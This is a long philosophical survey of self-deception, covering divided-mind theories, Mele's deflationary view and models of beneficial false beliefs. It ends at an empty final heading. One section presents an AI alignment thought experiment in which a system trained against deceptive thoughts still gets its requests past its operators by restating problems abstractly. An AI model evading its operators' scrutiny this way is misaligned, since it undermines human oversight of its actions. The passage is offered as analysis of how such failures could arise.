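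A reminder affects the two men differently. The visitor's question about the trains is enough to make Lewis bring his separate beliefs together. If a friend asks Carlos how many times he has failed, she raises the thought that started his efforts, and he may respond by talking faster about the examiner. Carlos's beliefs should be easier to reconcile when the motive goes away, whereas losing interest in Princeton would not help Lewis reconcile his. If Carlos moved to a city where he didn't need a car, he might cheerfully admit, without being told anything new, that he had never had much chance of passing.

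Davidson says little about how the boundary works. He calls such boundaries "conceptual aids" to describing irrationality coherently and says people don't discover them by introspection. This leaves him open to a version of Norby's complaint that compartments merely redescribe what they are supposed to explain. Cavell asks whether the desire itself creates the split or sends the principle into an existing second compartment, and how long the principle stays there. She points out that a lot must go with the principle, including the unwelcome evidence and every memory closely tied to the conflict.

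### Sartre's objection to the censor

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that dividing the mind only moved the problem. Freud's censor hides some thoughts and lets others through. Sartre argued that to tell them apart, it must know what it is hiding. But the censor is also supposed to keep the truth out of awareness, so it seems to know something and conceal it from itself. In Cavell's terms, Freud has reunited the deceiver and the deceived on the unconscious side. Dividing the censor into a part that knows and a part that doesn't raises the same question about those parts.

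According to Du Plessis (2022), in *A Philosophical Analysis of Sartre's Critique of Freud's Depth-psychological Account of Self-Deception*, Sartre's objection depends on the claim that self-deception requires conscious awareness of the incompatible beliefs. Pears replies, as Seabright reports it, that the censor isn't conscious in the way a whole person is. A subsystem could then use information without facing the problem a person faces when she tries not to know what she knows.

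The reply seems to stop the regress, because a censor that simply keeps the truth from the rest of the mind need not deceive itself. But then it is hard to see why this counts as *self*-deception. Baghramian and Nicholson cite the philosopher Alfred Mele's objection that such theories replace self-deception with deception between homunculi, or little people inside the head. Making the censor more like a person helps explain skilful avoidance, but it also makes the case look more like one agent fooling another.

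Davidson tries to avoid this by saying that his divisions don't need a little agent inside them, since he draws the boundaries where one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. *Does Freudian Theory Resolve "The Paradoxes of Irrationality"?* asks why, in that case, he began by saying that parts of the mind are in important respects like people. His wording is unfortunate, though he goes on to say that the analogy need not make them independent agents. He still has to explain how, without an agent to maintain it, a boundary ends up between the beliefs that conflict.

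### Avoiding a cue without knowing what it means

A mechanism can screen out information without understanding it. An email filter that deletes every message containing the word "invoice" will keep its owner from learning about his debts, though nothing in the filter represents a debt. Perhaps the mind's censor also works without understanding what it blocks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student, Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but never looks at her test results. When her teacher tries to speak to her after class, she rushes off. When the teacher sends her an email headed "your class performance", she feels a flash of dread at the thought of reading it and ignores the message.

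A simple filter could produce all this. Suppose Ellen once glimpsed a bad mark and it left her dreading anything connected with the class. If her attention turns away from whatever brings on the dread, she will leave the email unread. The filter responds to the email's heading and the feeling. It need not contain the belief that she is failing to keep her from reading it, so Sartre's argument does not apply.

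But such a filter should make predictable mistakes. Ellen would also avoid the teacher's email about a class trip, and she would open a plain envelope containing her marks. If she instead read every harmless message and missed only the damaging ones, even when they looked alike from the outside, something in her would have to register their contents, not just the heading. The cue reply therefore works for clumsy avoidance but becomes less plausible as the avoidance gets more accurate. To explain accurate avoidance, defenders of division can appeal to research suggesting that people pursue goals unconsciously yet flexibly, but the encyclopedia describes this research as controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception.

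The access view also helps answer a complaint that Baghramian and Nicholson report, that theories like Davidson's need extra divisions in the mind that ordinary thinking doesn't require. If people's beliefs already vary with context, a motivated person can use divisions that exist anyway. Ellen may have the bad news available when she looks at a test paper but not when she chats with friends, so she can keep the conflicting beliefs apart just by avoiding test papers. She would then have a motive for the division, but no part of her mind would have to create or maintain it.

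The drawback of this solution is that it barely requires a hidden belief. Ellen might run from the teacher because she knows she is failing, or merely because she fears she might be. Mele takes the second possibility to show that self-deception needs neither contradictory beliefs nor an intention to deceive. The psychologists Gur and Sackeim, and later Quattrone and Tversky, ran experiments that bear on whether people have both beliefs at once.

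### Division without a motive to hide

A mind can be divided without hiding anything from itself. Cavell contrasts repression with *dissociation*, an idea from the French psychologist Pierre Janet. He thought that a very frightening or unfamiliar experience might fail to connect with the rest of a person's memories. His patient Irene, aged 23, had nursed her mother for years and had hardly slept for sixty nights when her mother died. She laughed at the funeral, and later said people kept telling her that her mother was dead but she didn't believe it. Yet the sight of an empty bed could set off a performance lasting hours, in which she held a glass to an imaginary mouth, begged her mother to drink, and cried that the corpse had fallen to the floor.

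Irene seems to fit Davidson's description of someone who believes both p and not-p. On Janet's explanation, however, she had never integrated the memory, so no force was needed to keep it out. The bed prompted her to act out the memory, but she could begin to tell the story only after months of treatment. A single case can't decide between Janet and Freud, who would have looked for something Irene did not want to know. But it suggests that a division in someone's mind, even a painful one, is weak evidence that they had a motive for it.

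Scholars disagree about whether Davidson's account is closer to repression or to dissociation. Cavell finds it compatible with repression as Freud often described it. Smith (1999), in the chapter *Donald Davidson* of his book on Freud, classes it with dissociation and argues that Davidson failed to notice how incompatible his picture of the mind was with Freud's.

### Deceiving oneself to deceive others

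So far the motive for division has been comfort, but some self-deceivers make themselves miserable. A jealous husband may become convinced on scant evidence that his wife is unfaithful, although he wants her to be faithful. Pears suggested that the belief serves his desire to keep the marriage, because it keeps him alert to rivals. Davidson also allows that a self-deceiver may form a painful belief, though he admits that it is hard to say how the motive and the belief must then be related.

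The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better, a motive unrelated to how the belief feels. Someone who believes his own false claim has no lie to reveal through nervousness or hesitation, as a liar might. In *The Evolution and Psychology of Self-Deception* (2011), William von Hippel and Trivers added that a sincere believer avoids the mental effort of keeping a lie straight and may face less retribution if others discover that he was wrong.

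If people who overrated themselves tended to win more allies, natural selection could have favoured the tendency without any person or mental subsystem intending the result. This evolutionary account removes the dynamic paradox, at least for beliefs that arise this way, but it leaves open whether the accurate belief survives somewhere in the mind or never forms.

Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested the idea in *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 participants in total. After the participants did a demanding cognitive task, the experimenters told half of them that they could earn money by convincing other people, in a short face-to-face meeting, that they had done better than others. Before the meetings, all participants privately stated how well they thought they had done. Those who knew they could earn money were significantly more overconfident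 than the rest.

To test whether confidence makes people more persuasive, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants partly random feedback, so some became more confident through luck rather than better performance. These participants were also more persuasive in the meetings that followed.

These results are good evidence that a reason to persuade others can inflate people's opinions of themselves, but they are not evidence that the mind separates conflicting beliefs. The experimenters measured one belief per person, and a participant who had remembered her best answers and forgotten her worst would have given the same response as one who still held an accurate belief but could not access it.

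### Deception that no part of the system represents

A thought experiment from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, relies even less on a deceiver. Suppose developers train a system to drop any line of thought that it recognises as leading towards deception. They also give it a task that would go better if its operators looked less closely at some of its requests. The system notices that these requests are delayed, but whenever it starts to think about the people causing the delays, it drops the thought.

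The system still has general methods for getting around obstacles. For example, it can restate a problem in abstract terms, solve it, and translate the solution back into actions. In the abstract version, the operators are just another source of delay, so the problem doesn't trigger the trained aversion to deception. The system then finds a way to get its requests past the operators. Each step is useful, ordinary problem-solving, and the system never represents what it is doing as deception. The argument's conclusion is that removing deceptive thoughts may not be enough, because deceiving the operators would still help the system.

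The aversion in this story works like Ellen's filter. It blocks thoughts that look a certain way but misses the same content in an unfamiliar form, like the marks in the plain envelope. As in motivated division, the outcome looks planned, though there may be no planner who could describe the plan.

The two cases also differ greatly. Carlos misleads himself, and he has an unwelcome belief and a motive of his own for not facing it. The system in the story misleads other people and need not have any contradictory beliefs. Its barrier comes from its developers' training rather than from a wish to be spared something. The story is also invented, so it shows at most how such deception could arise.

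In the story, the system eventually notices that its thoughts about certain topics keep stopping for no apparent reason, and it begins to investigate. Ellen could do something similar without reading any emails. She might remember that she has hurried away from the same teacher three times and wonder why. She would then know that she was avoiding something, but she would have to look at her marks to learn that she was failing biology.

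## The deflationary view: self-deception without contradictory beliefs

On the deflationary view, whose leading defender is Alfred Mele, a self-deceiver believes something false because a motive has affected how she handled the evidence. She need never have believed the truth, so no part of her mind has to hide it. Ellen's fear that she might be failing biology is enough, on this view, to explain why she avoids her teacher.

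In *Real Self-Deception*, Mele (1998) traces the two puzzles about lying to oneself to the assumptions that a deceiver always believes the truth and always deceives on purpose. Both are false even when one person deceives another. Mele once told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, because he mistakenly thought they were. In one ordinary sense he deceived his son, though he believed what he said and did not intend to mislead him. Self-deception differs from an innocent mistake like this because the error is motivated.

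### How a wish affects a belief

The psychologist Ziva Kunda asked 75 women and 86 men to read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced, so the women were probably not sceptical just because coffee drinkers know more about coffee. When Kunda used an article describing milder dangers, the difference between the two groups of women disappeared.

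The heavy consumers may have read the article more critically or less carefully than the others. Either way, as Mele points out, they need not have found it convincing first and then talked themselves out of it.

People also make biased judgments when they have no stake in the answer. Many overestimate how many English words begin with "r" compared with how many have it as their third letter, because words are easier to recall by their first letter. People testing a hypothesis tend to look for evidence that confirms it. Mele suggests that desires influence belief through these ordinary biases. Hoping that something is true can lead a person to test that hypothesis, and can make the evidence for it more vivid and so easier to remember.

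The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Allison, who believes against most of her evidence that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Suppose the girl reads far below the level of her class and two teachers have recommended an assessment. Mele describes four ways in which Allison's wish could affect her belief:

- She dismisses evidence against it, deciding that the teachers expect too much.
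- She counts unfavourable evidence in its favour, taking her daughter's refusal to read as a sign that she is bright and bored.
- She dwells on the one evening when the girl read a whole picture book aloud.
- She searches for stories about late readers who did well, and never opens the school's leaflet on dyslexia.

At no point does she conclude that her daughter has difficulties and then try to get rid of that conclusion.

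Davidson would say that Allison, like Carlos, must be aware of what her evidence supports. Mele replies that this requirement makes self-deception too much like carrying out a plan. A teacher's note can frighten Allison before she has formed any view about whether it is stronger evidence than the picture book.

### Mele's conditions

Mele first proposed four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a person to enter self-deception in acquiring a belief that p. *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele 2012) adds two more.

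1. The belief that p is false.
2. She treats evidence that bears on p, or seems to, in a way biased by a motive.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal, "nondeviant" way.
4. Her evidence supports not-p better than it supports p.
5. She consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-p.
6. She reaches the belief through reflective, critical reasoning, and is wrong to think that this reasoning is properly directed.

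The first condition only reflects what "deceived" means, since nobody is deceived in believing something true. The third excludes flukes. If Allison hit her head while hunting for the picture book and woke up convinced that her daughter was fine, she would not be self-deceived. The sixth excludes cases like that of a hungry cat that mistakes a noise for food falling into its bowl. The cat's desire may have biased what it heard, but few people would call the cat self-deceived.

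Together the conditions are enough for self-deception, but Mele does not think each of them is necessary. He added the last two to satisfy critics who found the original four too easy to meet.

### The cost of being wrong

People often want something to be true without deceiving themselves about it. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that Mele's account can't explain why desires bias some beliefs but not others. Mele's answer draws on work by the psychologists James Friedrich, Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman, who hold that people try to avoid mistakes with serious consequences when they test hypotheses.

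On this theory, a person stops investigating a hypothesis when her confidence reaches one of two thresholds, one for accepting it and one for rejecting it. Each threshold rises the more she dreads holding the resulting belief falsely, and both fall the more effort further investigation would take.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Allison needs 60 per cent confidence to accept that her daughter is fine, but 95 per cent confidence to accept that her daughter has difficulties. If she reaches 65 per cent confidence that her daughter is fine, she stops looking. If the thresholds were reversed, she would keep asking questions at 65 per cent.

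Thresholds alone would not make Allison believe something against her evidence. If she weighed the evidence fairly, she would be less than 50 per cent confident that her daughter was fine, and would not reach even the lower threshold. But Mele argues that her dread of one mistake also leads her to look for good news and to read ambiguous news as good. She need not believe that searching this way will protect her from anything, so she has no strategy to conceal from herself.

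The theory also allows two people with the same wish to treat the evidence differently. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Josh hopes that his favourite chocolate doesn't come from exploited farmers. He is easily satisfied that it doesn't, because no other chocolate gives him the same pleasure. If he worked for a fair-trade organisation, he might hope for the same thing just as strongly, but he would take bad news more seriously because a mistake would damage his credibility. The theory also fits the jealous husband, who needs little evidence to suspect his wife because the mistake he most wants to avoid is trusting her when she is unfaithful.

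Bermúdez objects that someone can have the right costs and still not deceive herself. Defenders of the theory reply that nobody has a complete account of how beliefs form, and that intentions to deceive oneself don't always succeed either. This reply seems fair, but a theorist who infers Josh's costs from what he ends up believing has explained very little. A proper test would measure his costs before finding out what he ends up believing.

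### Looking for a belief that isn't there

If Mele is right, Allison could consider everything she believes about her daughter at once and find no contradiction. She believes that her daughter is fine and that there is some chance she isn't. These beliefs are consistent, just as someone can believe it will stay dry and still take an umbrella in case it rains. Lewis, however, did have contradictory beliefs about Princeton, and he needed to bring them together to notice the contradiction.

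Instead, she would have to examine how she reached her belief. She could ask what she would conclude from the same school reports if they were about a neighbour's child. Mele describes Don, who decides that the referees misunderstood the article they rejected. A few weeks later, he rereads their comments more impartially and sees that they were right.

Rereading worked for Don because the evidence was in front of him. It might not help Betty, a campaign worker who hopes that the rumours of her candidate's sexism are false. She combs through his voting record and questions her own colleagues, but misses more obvious evidence against him. The evidence she ends up with may favour him, but Mele still counts her as self-deceived, so he doesn't regard the fourth condition as necessary. If Betty reviewed her notes fairly, she would reach the same conclusion again, so to detect her self-deception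 she has to ask where she didn't look.

People who have stopped deceiving themselves often say that they knew the truth all along. In *Post-Self-Deception Judgements*, Orlandi (2024) attributes such statements to hindsight bias, which makes past events seem easier to predict than they were, rather than to a hidden belief. In her example, Sasha insists for months that her husband is faithful despite late nights and a flirty text message. When he admits to an affair, she says she always knew. The abstract of the full article, on PhilPeople's *Martina Orlandi* page, adds that these people only suspected the truth.

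Orlandi's explanation shows that Sasha's confession is poor evidence of a hidden belief, though it doesn't show that Sasha had none. It also suggests that the confession could do harm, because if Sasha thinks she knew all along, she has little reason to work out how she misread the evidence, and may misread it again.

### Tension and avoidance

Critics object that Mele's self-deceivers have too little inner conflict. Robert Audi, Eric Funkhouser and others think genuine self-deception involves a conflict like the one between Ellen's confident words and her dread of her teacher's emails. A stronger example is Amélie Rorty's Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually affectionate letters, as if she were about to leave. Some critics conclude from such behaviour that the self-deceiver believes the unwelcome truth.

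Mele replies that a suspicion of cancer would also explain why Dr Androvna makes a will. If she thinks there is a significant chance that she has cancer, she has good reason to make one. She can think this while believing that she is probably healthy.

His reply works because wills and letters are sensible precautions even when death is unlikely. The reply would be less convincing if she gave up her practice and gave away her dog, which would make little sense unless she was nearly sure she was dying. To show that a self-deceiver believes the truth, critics need behaviour that suspicion alone would not justify. Avoiding bad news isn't enough, because people who are unsure avoid it too.

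Mele also denies that self-deception requires tension. He thinks a bigot who meets the first four conditions has deceived himself, even if he never doubts his belief. Funkhouser and Audi would call this self-delusion. Deflationists can answer that someone who knows the truth and merely avoids thinking about it isn't deceived.

Mele and Audi each claim to describe what people ordinarily mean by "self-deception". Isern-Mas and Hannikainen (2025), in *Self-Deception: A Case Study in Folk Conceptual Structure*, found in two experiments that people treat several features, including intent, motive and a change of belief, as sufficient but not necessary for self-deception. Ordinary usage therefore seems too permissive to settle the dispute between Mele and Audi.

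The deflationary view has an advantage if Trivers is right that people deceive themselves to deceive others. An unconscious belief in the truth might still cause nervousness and give the deceiver away. Mele argues that natural selection would favor self-deceivers who never had the true belief.

### Breaking one's own rules

Orlandi (2020), in *Undeceiving Ourselves*, agrees with Mele that a self-deceiver has a single false belief and didn't set out to acquire it. But she argues that, besides resulting from a biased treatment of evidence, the belief must violate the person's own norms for forming beliefs.

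She calls some of these norms "bland" because they only help a person get around, such as a norm of trusting the clock at the post office. Others are "loaded" because they also matter to the person's identity, give her a place in a community or carry an emotional charge. Orlandi's father is a doctor who prides himself on deferring to experts. In 2020, when her wedding had to wait for a coronavirus vaccine, he insisted that one would arrive by September because Donald Trump had promised it. She told him that Anthony Fauci, an expert, expected it in 2021. He defended Trump's date, wavering between confidence and nagging doubt, but was eventually amazed that he had trusted Trump over Fauci.

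This explains the father's unease without positing a second belief about the vaccine, since he was breaking a rule that mattered to him. Someone who breaks a bland norm, for instance by believing that Sleepy Hollow is a real town because of a story she knows is fiction, may just laugh when a friend corrects her. The explanation would be circular if distress at breaking a norm were the only sign that the norm was loaded. Orlandi partly avoids this by giving other signs, such as how strongly the person resists revising the norm.

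Her account also leaves an agent something to detect by introspection. The father could have compared his belief about September with his rule about experts and seen that they didn't fit. A rule about whom to trust isn't a claim about vaccines, so the two don't contradict each other, but once he noticed the mismatch, he would have known where to look.

Orlandi says that on accounts like Mele's, people stop deceiving themselves when there is too much contrary evidence to explain away. She objects that this can come too late and may teach them nothing about their mistake. She thinks it is better for them to talk the matter through with someone they trust, or to recognise their own situation in someone else's. Allison might listen to a friend explaining away his son's trouble at school, feel sorry for him, and realise that she has been doing the same. Orlandi thinks the sympathy matters because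 people often spot self-deception in others without applying the lesson to themselves.

Both routes are plausible, but they give little reason to prefer Orlandi's account to Mele's. Mele could accept that Allison learns from her friend, because the friend's case shows her what biased reasoning looks like. Orlandi argues that rival accounts can't explain someone who gives up a comforting belief when the costs haven't changed. But enough new evidence could take Allison past even a 95 per cent threshold while her costs stayed the same.

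### Language models without a single believer

On Mele's account, a self-deceiver has only one of the two contradictory beliefs. Some philosophers deny that language models contradict themselves, but for a different reason. They think a model isn't a single believer that could have both beliefs. The same model may play a pharmacist in one conversation and a herbalist in another. If the two characters disagree about a remedy, the model doesn't contradict itself on this view, just as a novelist doesn't when two of her characters argue.

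Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds defend a view of this kind in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They imagine a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot is supposed to be thinking of an object. The chatbot names an object when the user gives up, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one that also fits all its earlier answers, because it had never settled on either. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), David Chalmers asks whether a user is talking to the model itself, to a copy running on particular hardware, or to something tied to the conversation. He favours the last kind of answer, which would mean that conflicting replies in separate conversations come from different speakers.

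This is convincing for role play but less so when a model has to act. Suppose a model runs a pharmacy's stockroom. In a chat with staff it gives a vaccine's shelf life as four weeks, but on an order form it enters two. When a batch is three weeks old, the model must either throw it away or send it out, and each choice fits only one of its answers.

It is better to decide beforehand what counts as one agent, for example a system with a single task and a shared store of records. By that standard, the pharmacist and the herbalist can be separate characters, while the stockroom system is one agent relying on conflicting information. Without such a standard, a defender could attribute the chat, the form and the decision to three different characters. Adding a new character for every conflicting answer could explain anything, as could adding a new compartment for every piece of behaviour.

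Actions can also show whether a role affects more than what the model says. If the model orders the same medicines as the pharmacist and as the herbalist, the herbalist's opinions are probably a performance. If its orders change with the role, the pharmacy has a problem whether it regards the model as one inconsistent agent or as several consistent ones, and someone will have to compare the orders to discover the problem.

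## The rational self-delusion view: when an agent does well to keep a false belief apart

The pharmacy would be safer if its stockroom system used one shelf life everywhere. But some philosophers and economists argue that an agent can benefit from dividing its beliefs, or even from having false ones. These claims are separate, because someone might think compartments are useful for limiting the harm that false beliefs do, yet still think it would be better to have no false beliefs at all. A further argument is needed to show that an agent should ever want a false belief.

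### Containing the damage

Egan argued in *Seeing and believing* (2008) that even an agent with unlimited processing power could have good reasons to keep some of its beliefs separate from others. Some ways of forming beliefs are unreliable, and an agent may be stuck with one of them. If it keeps the resulting beliefs away from the rest, they produce fewer false conclusions and misdirect less of its behaviour.

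People may well be in this position. Mandelbaum and several other researchers hold that people believe information automatically as they take it in, and that rejecting it afterwards takes effort. Suppose Nadia is busy cooking when she hears an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures infections, and she believes it. She might stop taking her antibiotics if all her beliefs guided everything she did, but if this one comes to mind only when she buys tea, she wastes a few pounds.

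The boundary also protects the false belief, because what Nadia knows about infections can't correct it while the two stay apart. Not every boundary would help her, either. Egan points out that a driver in Baltimore needs her beliefs about Baltimore and can do without the ones about New Brunswick, but she would do very badly if each set came to mind only in the other city. Nadia would be in similar trouble if she thought of the tea at the hospital and of antibiotics only in the tea shop. So Egan's argument shows that some divisions would be better for her than unity, but not that her actual ones are.

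He compares a fragmented agent with the unified agent it could realistically be. Suppose the evidence supports p. An agent that believes not-p in every context ignores the evidence everywhere, while one that believes p in some contexts and has no opinion in others responds to it at least some of the time. Believing p in every context would be better still, but an agent that forms beliefs unreliably may not be able to do that.

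Egan also considers beliefs that people can't live without. A philosophy student becomes convinced that nothing ever causes anything, yet she can't play billiards without expecting the balls to move when she hits them. She might do best to use the sceptical belief in seminars and the ordinary one at billiards. She has retrieved both beliefs, compared them and recognised that they conflict. One of them must be false, and she doesn't want to believe anything false, but she keeps both because she can't refute the sceptical belief or manage without the ordinary one.

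### Different tasks, different outlooks

Lengbeyer defends compartments even for agents whose beliefs come from good sources. He argues that people move quickly between practical situations that call for different ways of thinking. If a person stores her beliefs in clusters tied to familiar situations, she can find the useful ones faster and use a simplified idea where it works best, without a more accurate one interfering. For example, a carpenter laying a floor treats the earth as flat, though she would mention its curvature if her son asked why ships disappear over the horizon.

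The carpenter need not contradict herself, because she may believe only that the earth is flat enough for a floor. Many other useful simplifications need not involve a contradiction either. A better example for Lengbeyer is a Japanese astronomer who treats the sun sometimes as a god and sometimes as a natural object to investigate. The philosopher Simon Evnine takes this example from Peter Geach.

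Evnine thinks such cases are exceptions. He argues that to cope with a complicated world, a person needs to be able to use everything she knows that might be relevant. He also asks how something can count as a belief if the person doesn't use it when it is relevant. Lengbeyer replies that Evnine assumes a belief is relevant whenever it concerns the topic at hand. The astronomer's belief that the sun is a god concerns the same topic as his measurements but doesn't help him make them. It can still be a belief even if he doesn't use it in the observatory, because it guides him when he prays.

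This seems right about the astronomer, but it could excuse too much. A doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient she knows is allergic to it could say that the allergy wasn't relevant to the task as she saw it. To criticise her, Lengbeyer needs a standard by which she can be wrong about what is relevant. The obvious one is whether remembering the allergy would have helped her do the task better.

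The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti also objects that people sometimes refuse to correct inconsistencies they know about. Her main example is a problem devised by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. People tend to prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone. They tend to prefer the gamble when the same programmes are described in terms of deaths. Some would not change their answers even after an explanation. Such preferences can lead a person to accept bets that together lose money whatever happens.

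Lengbeyer suggests that the two descriptions create a conflict between relevance to the topic and usefulness for the immediate task. He adds that conflicts which look simultaneous may be rapid shifts between very small tasks. But a health official who has heard both descriptions still has to choose one programme, and it is hard to see what two tasks she could be shifting between. It is also hard to see what evidence could count against these shifts if they can be too quick for anyone to notice.

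### Entering a compartment on purpose

None of this shows that a false belief is worth having for its own sake. To show that an agent should want a false belief, one has to show that believing it does something that sensible caution would not. Egan mentions cases in which an animal is safer if it is guided by the belief that a predator is nearby, even if the evidence suggests otherwise, because fleeing needlessly does little harm and missing a predator may be fatal. But the animal could run just as fast if it thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a predator.

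Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Dark Arts of Rationality* that keeping a false belief apart can provide motivation. He observed that people can't simply decide to be more motivated, but he had found that some beliefs made him more productive even though he knew they were wrong. He therefore kept such beliefs in a compartment and entered it when he needed them, a practice he called *intentional compartmentalization*.

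One of these beliefs was "My Willpower Does Not Deplete". Soares acknowledged in the same essay that his willpower did deplete. But when he was studying and began to tell himself it had run out, he answered with the slogan and could often carry on. The more accurate "My Willpower is Not Depleted Yet" worked less well for him. Another such belief was that no idea was beyond his grasp. He gave this a moderately high probability in general but treated it as certain inside the compartment, which helped him face technical subjects far above his level.

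He distinguished this "local belief" from what he believed "globally". He also told readers to keep checking the beliefs in their compartments against their actual beliefs, and to be careful to keep the false ones inside those compartments.

Soares said he didn't fully believe what was in the compartments but could act as if he did. By Elga and Rayo's standard, that probably isn't enough for belief. Someone who believed his willpower never ran out would plan to study twenty hours a day, and Soares made no such plans. The slogan seems closer to encouragement than to a belief about willpower.

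A riskier technique, "willful inconsistency", comes closer to real belief. Soares says he convinced his intuitions that dangerous AI would almost certainly arrive within about twenty years, while his considered view was much less certain and allowed for decades more. He wanted the urgency because he had decided to specialise in that problem, and a sober view of its uncertainty tempted him to work on everything at once. He couldn't stop holding this belief when he no longer needed it, and it guided him whenever he wasn't paying attention. He warned that the technique could cause guilt, intense stress and a lot of cognitive dissonance, and generally advised against it.

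Soares later disowned the essay. A note at the top says that readers can get all the benefits he described without ever compromising the accuracy of their beliefs. A commenter who agreed with most of Soares's practical advice had already offered an explanation: he thought the extra motivation came from attention rather than a false belief. A musician who keeps daydreaming about fame while she practices will play badly, and she can stop daydreaming without believing anything false. This explains Soares's experience at least as well as a false belief does, though one man's reports about his own productivity can't settle which explanation is right.

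### The pleasures of optimism

Some economic models offer a different reason for wanting a false belief, which is that it feels good. Brunnermeier and Parker, in *Optimal Expectations*, assume that people enjoy looking forward to good things. An investor who overestimates her returns is happier while she waits. She also makes worse decisions, because in their model the same beliefs determine both how she feels about the future and how she invests.

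They define the best beliefs as those that make a person happiest on average over her life, where the average uses the true probabilities. An investor who buys in one period and spends the proceeds in the next gets half of her well-being from the satisfaction she expects and half from the satisfaction she actually receives on average.

A little optimism always pays in cases like this. An investor who has chosen the best possible portfolio loses almost nothing by changing it slightly, just as a walker at the top of a rounded hill loses almost no height by taking one step. In a simplified version, if *e* is the size of her bias, she gains about *ae* in pleasant anticipation and loses about *be*² through worse choices, where *a* and *b* are positive numbers. Her net gain is

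*ae* − *be*²

which is greatest when *e* = *a*/2*b*. So the best amount of bias is above zero, and it shrinks as mistakes become more expensive.

The model explains why people might buy lottery tickets that lose money on average, since a ticket lets its owner dream of winning. It can also produce disagreement in which people on both sides of a bet overestimate their chances of winning. In one worked example, a risky asset has a 75 per cent chance of a good return. In equilibrium, 78 per cent of investors think the chance is 82 per cent and buy the asset, while the other 22 per cent think it is 38 per cent and bet against it.

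Each of these investors has one coherent set of beliefs and acts on all of it, so she has no belief to keep apart from the rest. Like Mele's self-deceivers, she could search her mind for a contradiction and find none. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the process that biases her beliefs is unconscious and that she doesn't know it exists. They admit that if she knew someone or something had selected her beliefs from a limited range, she might begin to question them. A theory that allowed for this would have to cover only errors she couldn't detect.

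They also suggest, more speculatively, that people start out optimistic and think harder when they have more to lose. As with Sartre's censor, this does not require hidden knowledge of the truth, because a crude cue such as the size of a bet could prompt an investor to think again.

### Forgetting bad news and allowing for it

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, any effect of optimism on a person's actions is harmful. In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole describe people who benefit because optimism changes what they do. These people plan to work hard tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes they find the effort too unpleasant. Confidence can make up for their weak willpower. Bénabou and Tirole mention other reasons to think well of oneself, including that it feels good and helps to convince other people, but they focus mainly on motivation.

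Suppose Maya is planning to write a grant application. Success would be worth 100 points to her, and the effort of writing it would be as bad as losing 30 points. When she plans ahead, she thinks the work is worth doing if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. When she sits down to write, the effort is immediate but the reward is still distant, so she values the reward only half as much and will work only if she thinks the chance is above 60 per cent.

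Maya sometimes receives bad news about her ability, such as a harsh comment from a colleague. Her chance of success is 40 per cent if she has received bad news and 80 per cent if she hasn't. If she remembers bad news, she gives up, although she would have accepted a 40 per cent chance when she made the plan. Her earlier self therefore has a reason to make her later self forget the bad news.

Bénabou and Tirole assume that people can influence what they will remember, within limits and sometimes with drawbacks. Maya can reread praise, avoid the colleague, or pick a fight that distracts her from the details of what he said. They also assume that she can lose memories but can't invent them. If bad news arrives half the time and she forgets it 80 per cent of the time, 100 occasions look like this on average.

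| | No bad news arrived | Bad news arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Maya recalls bad news | 0 | 10 |
| Maya recalls none | 50 | 40 |

When Maya recalls no bad news, what should she conclude? If she ignores her forgetting, she is certain that none arrived and expects to succeed with a chance of 80 per cent. If she allows for it, she reasons that she recalls none on 90 occasions out of 100, and that none arrived on 50 of those. The probability that all is well is therefore

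0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 56 per cent.

In general, if *q* is the probability that no bad news arrives and λ is the probability of remembering it when it does, then the probability that none arrived, given that the person remembers none, is *q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − λ)). Bénabou and Tirole also consider people who only partly allow for their forgetting. If Maya counted only half of the occasions on which she forgets, her estimate would be 0.5/0.7, or about 71 per cent.

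With the full correction, Maya puts her chance of success at about 62 per cent (56 per cent of 80 plus 44 per cent of 40), which is just enough to make her work. So forgetting can help her even if she knows that she forgets, and how often. She knows that bad news is missing from 40 of the 90 occasions when her memory is clean, but she can't work out from her habits which 40 they are, or what her colleague said.

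Her doubts can also hurt her, because they make good news less convincing. Suppose the effort costs her 35 instead of 30, so that she needs a 70 per cent chance of success before she will work. When she remembers no criticism, she puts her chance at only 62 per cent, so she gives up even on the 50 occasions when nobody criticised her. If her memory were reliable, she would have worked on all 50. Bénabou and Tirole show that suppressing bad news can leave a person better or worse off, depending on how often the effort costs this much.

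Maya may suppress bad news even if she would be better off facing it. If she usually forgets bad news, recalling none does little to reassure her, so forgetting once more is unlikely to make her overconfident. If she usually remembers it, recalling none is very reassuring, and forgetting a single criticism could lead her to attempt something hopeless. Each habit therefore reinforces itself, and two people with the same willpower could settle into opposite habits. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that friends or therapists can help someone out of the worse one.

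The model assumes that Maya knows roughly how selective her memory is. In life, she would have to learn this, perhaps by finding old letters or hearing a friend describe a meeting she remembered differently. In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) study the long-run outcomes for agents who are more likely to recall some events than others. They find a close connection with agents who learn from experience using a mistaken model of the world, which suggests that experience alone may not correct the bias. Charles Darwin, whom Bénabou and Tirole quote, made it a rule to immediately write down any fact that went against his general results, because he had found that he forgot such facts more easily than welcome ones.

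### Yudkowsky against doublethink

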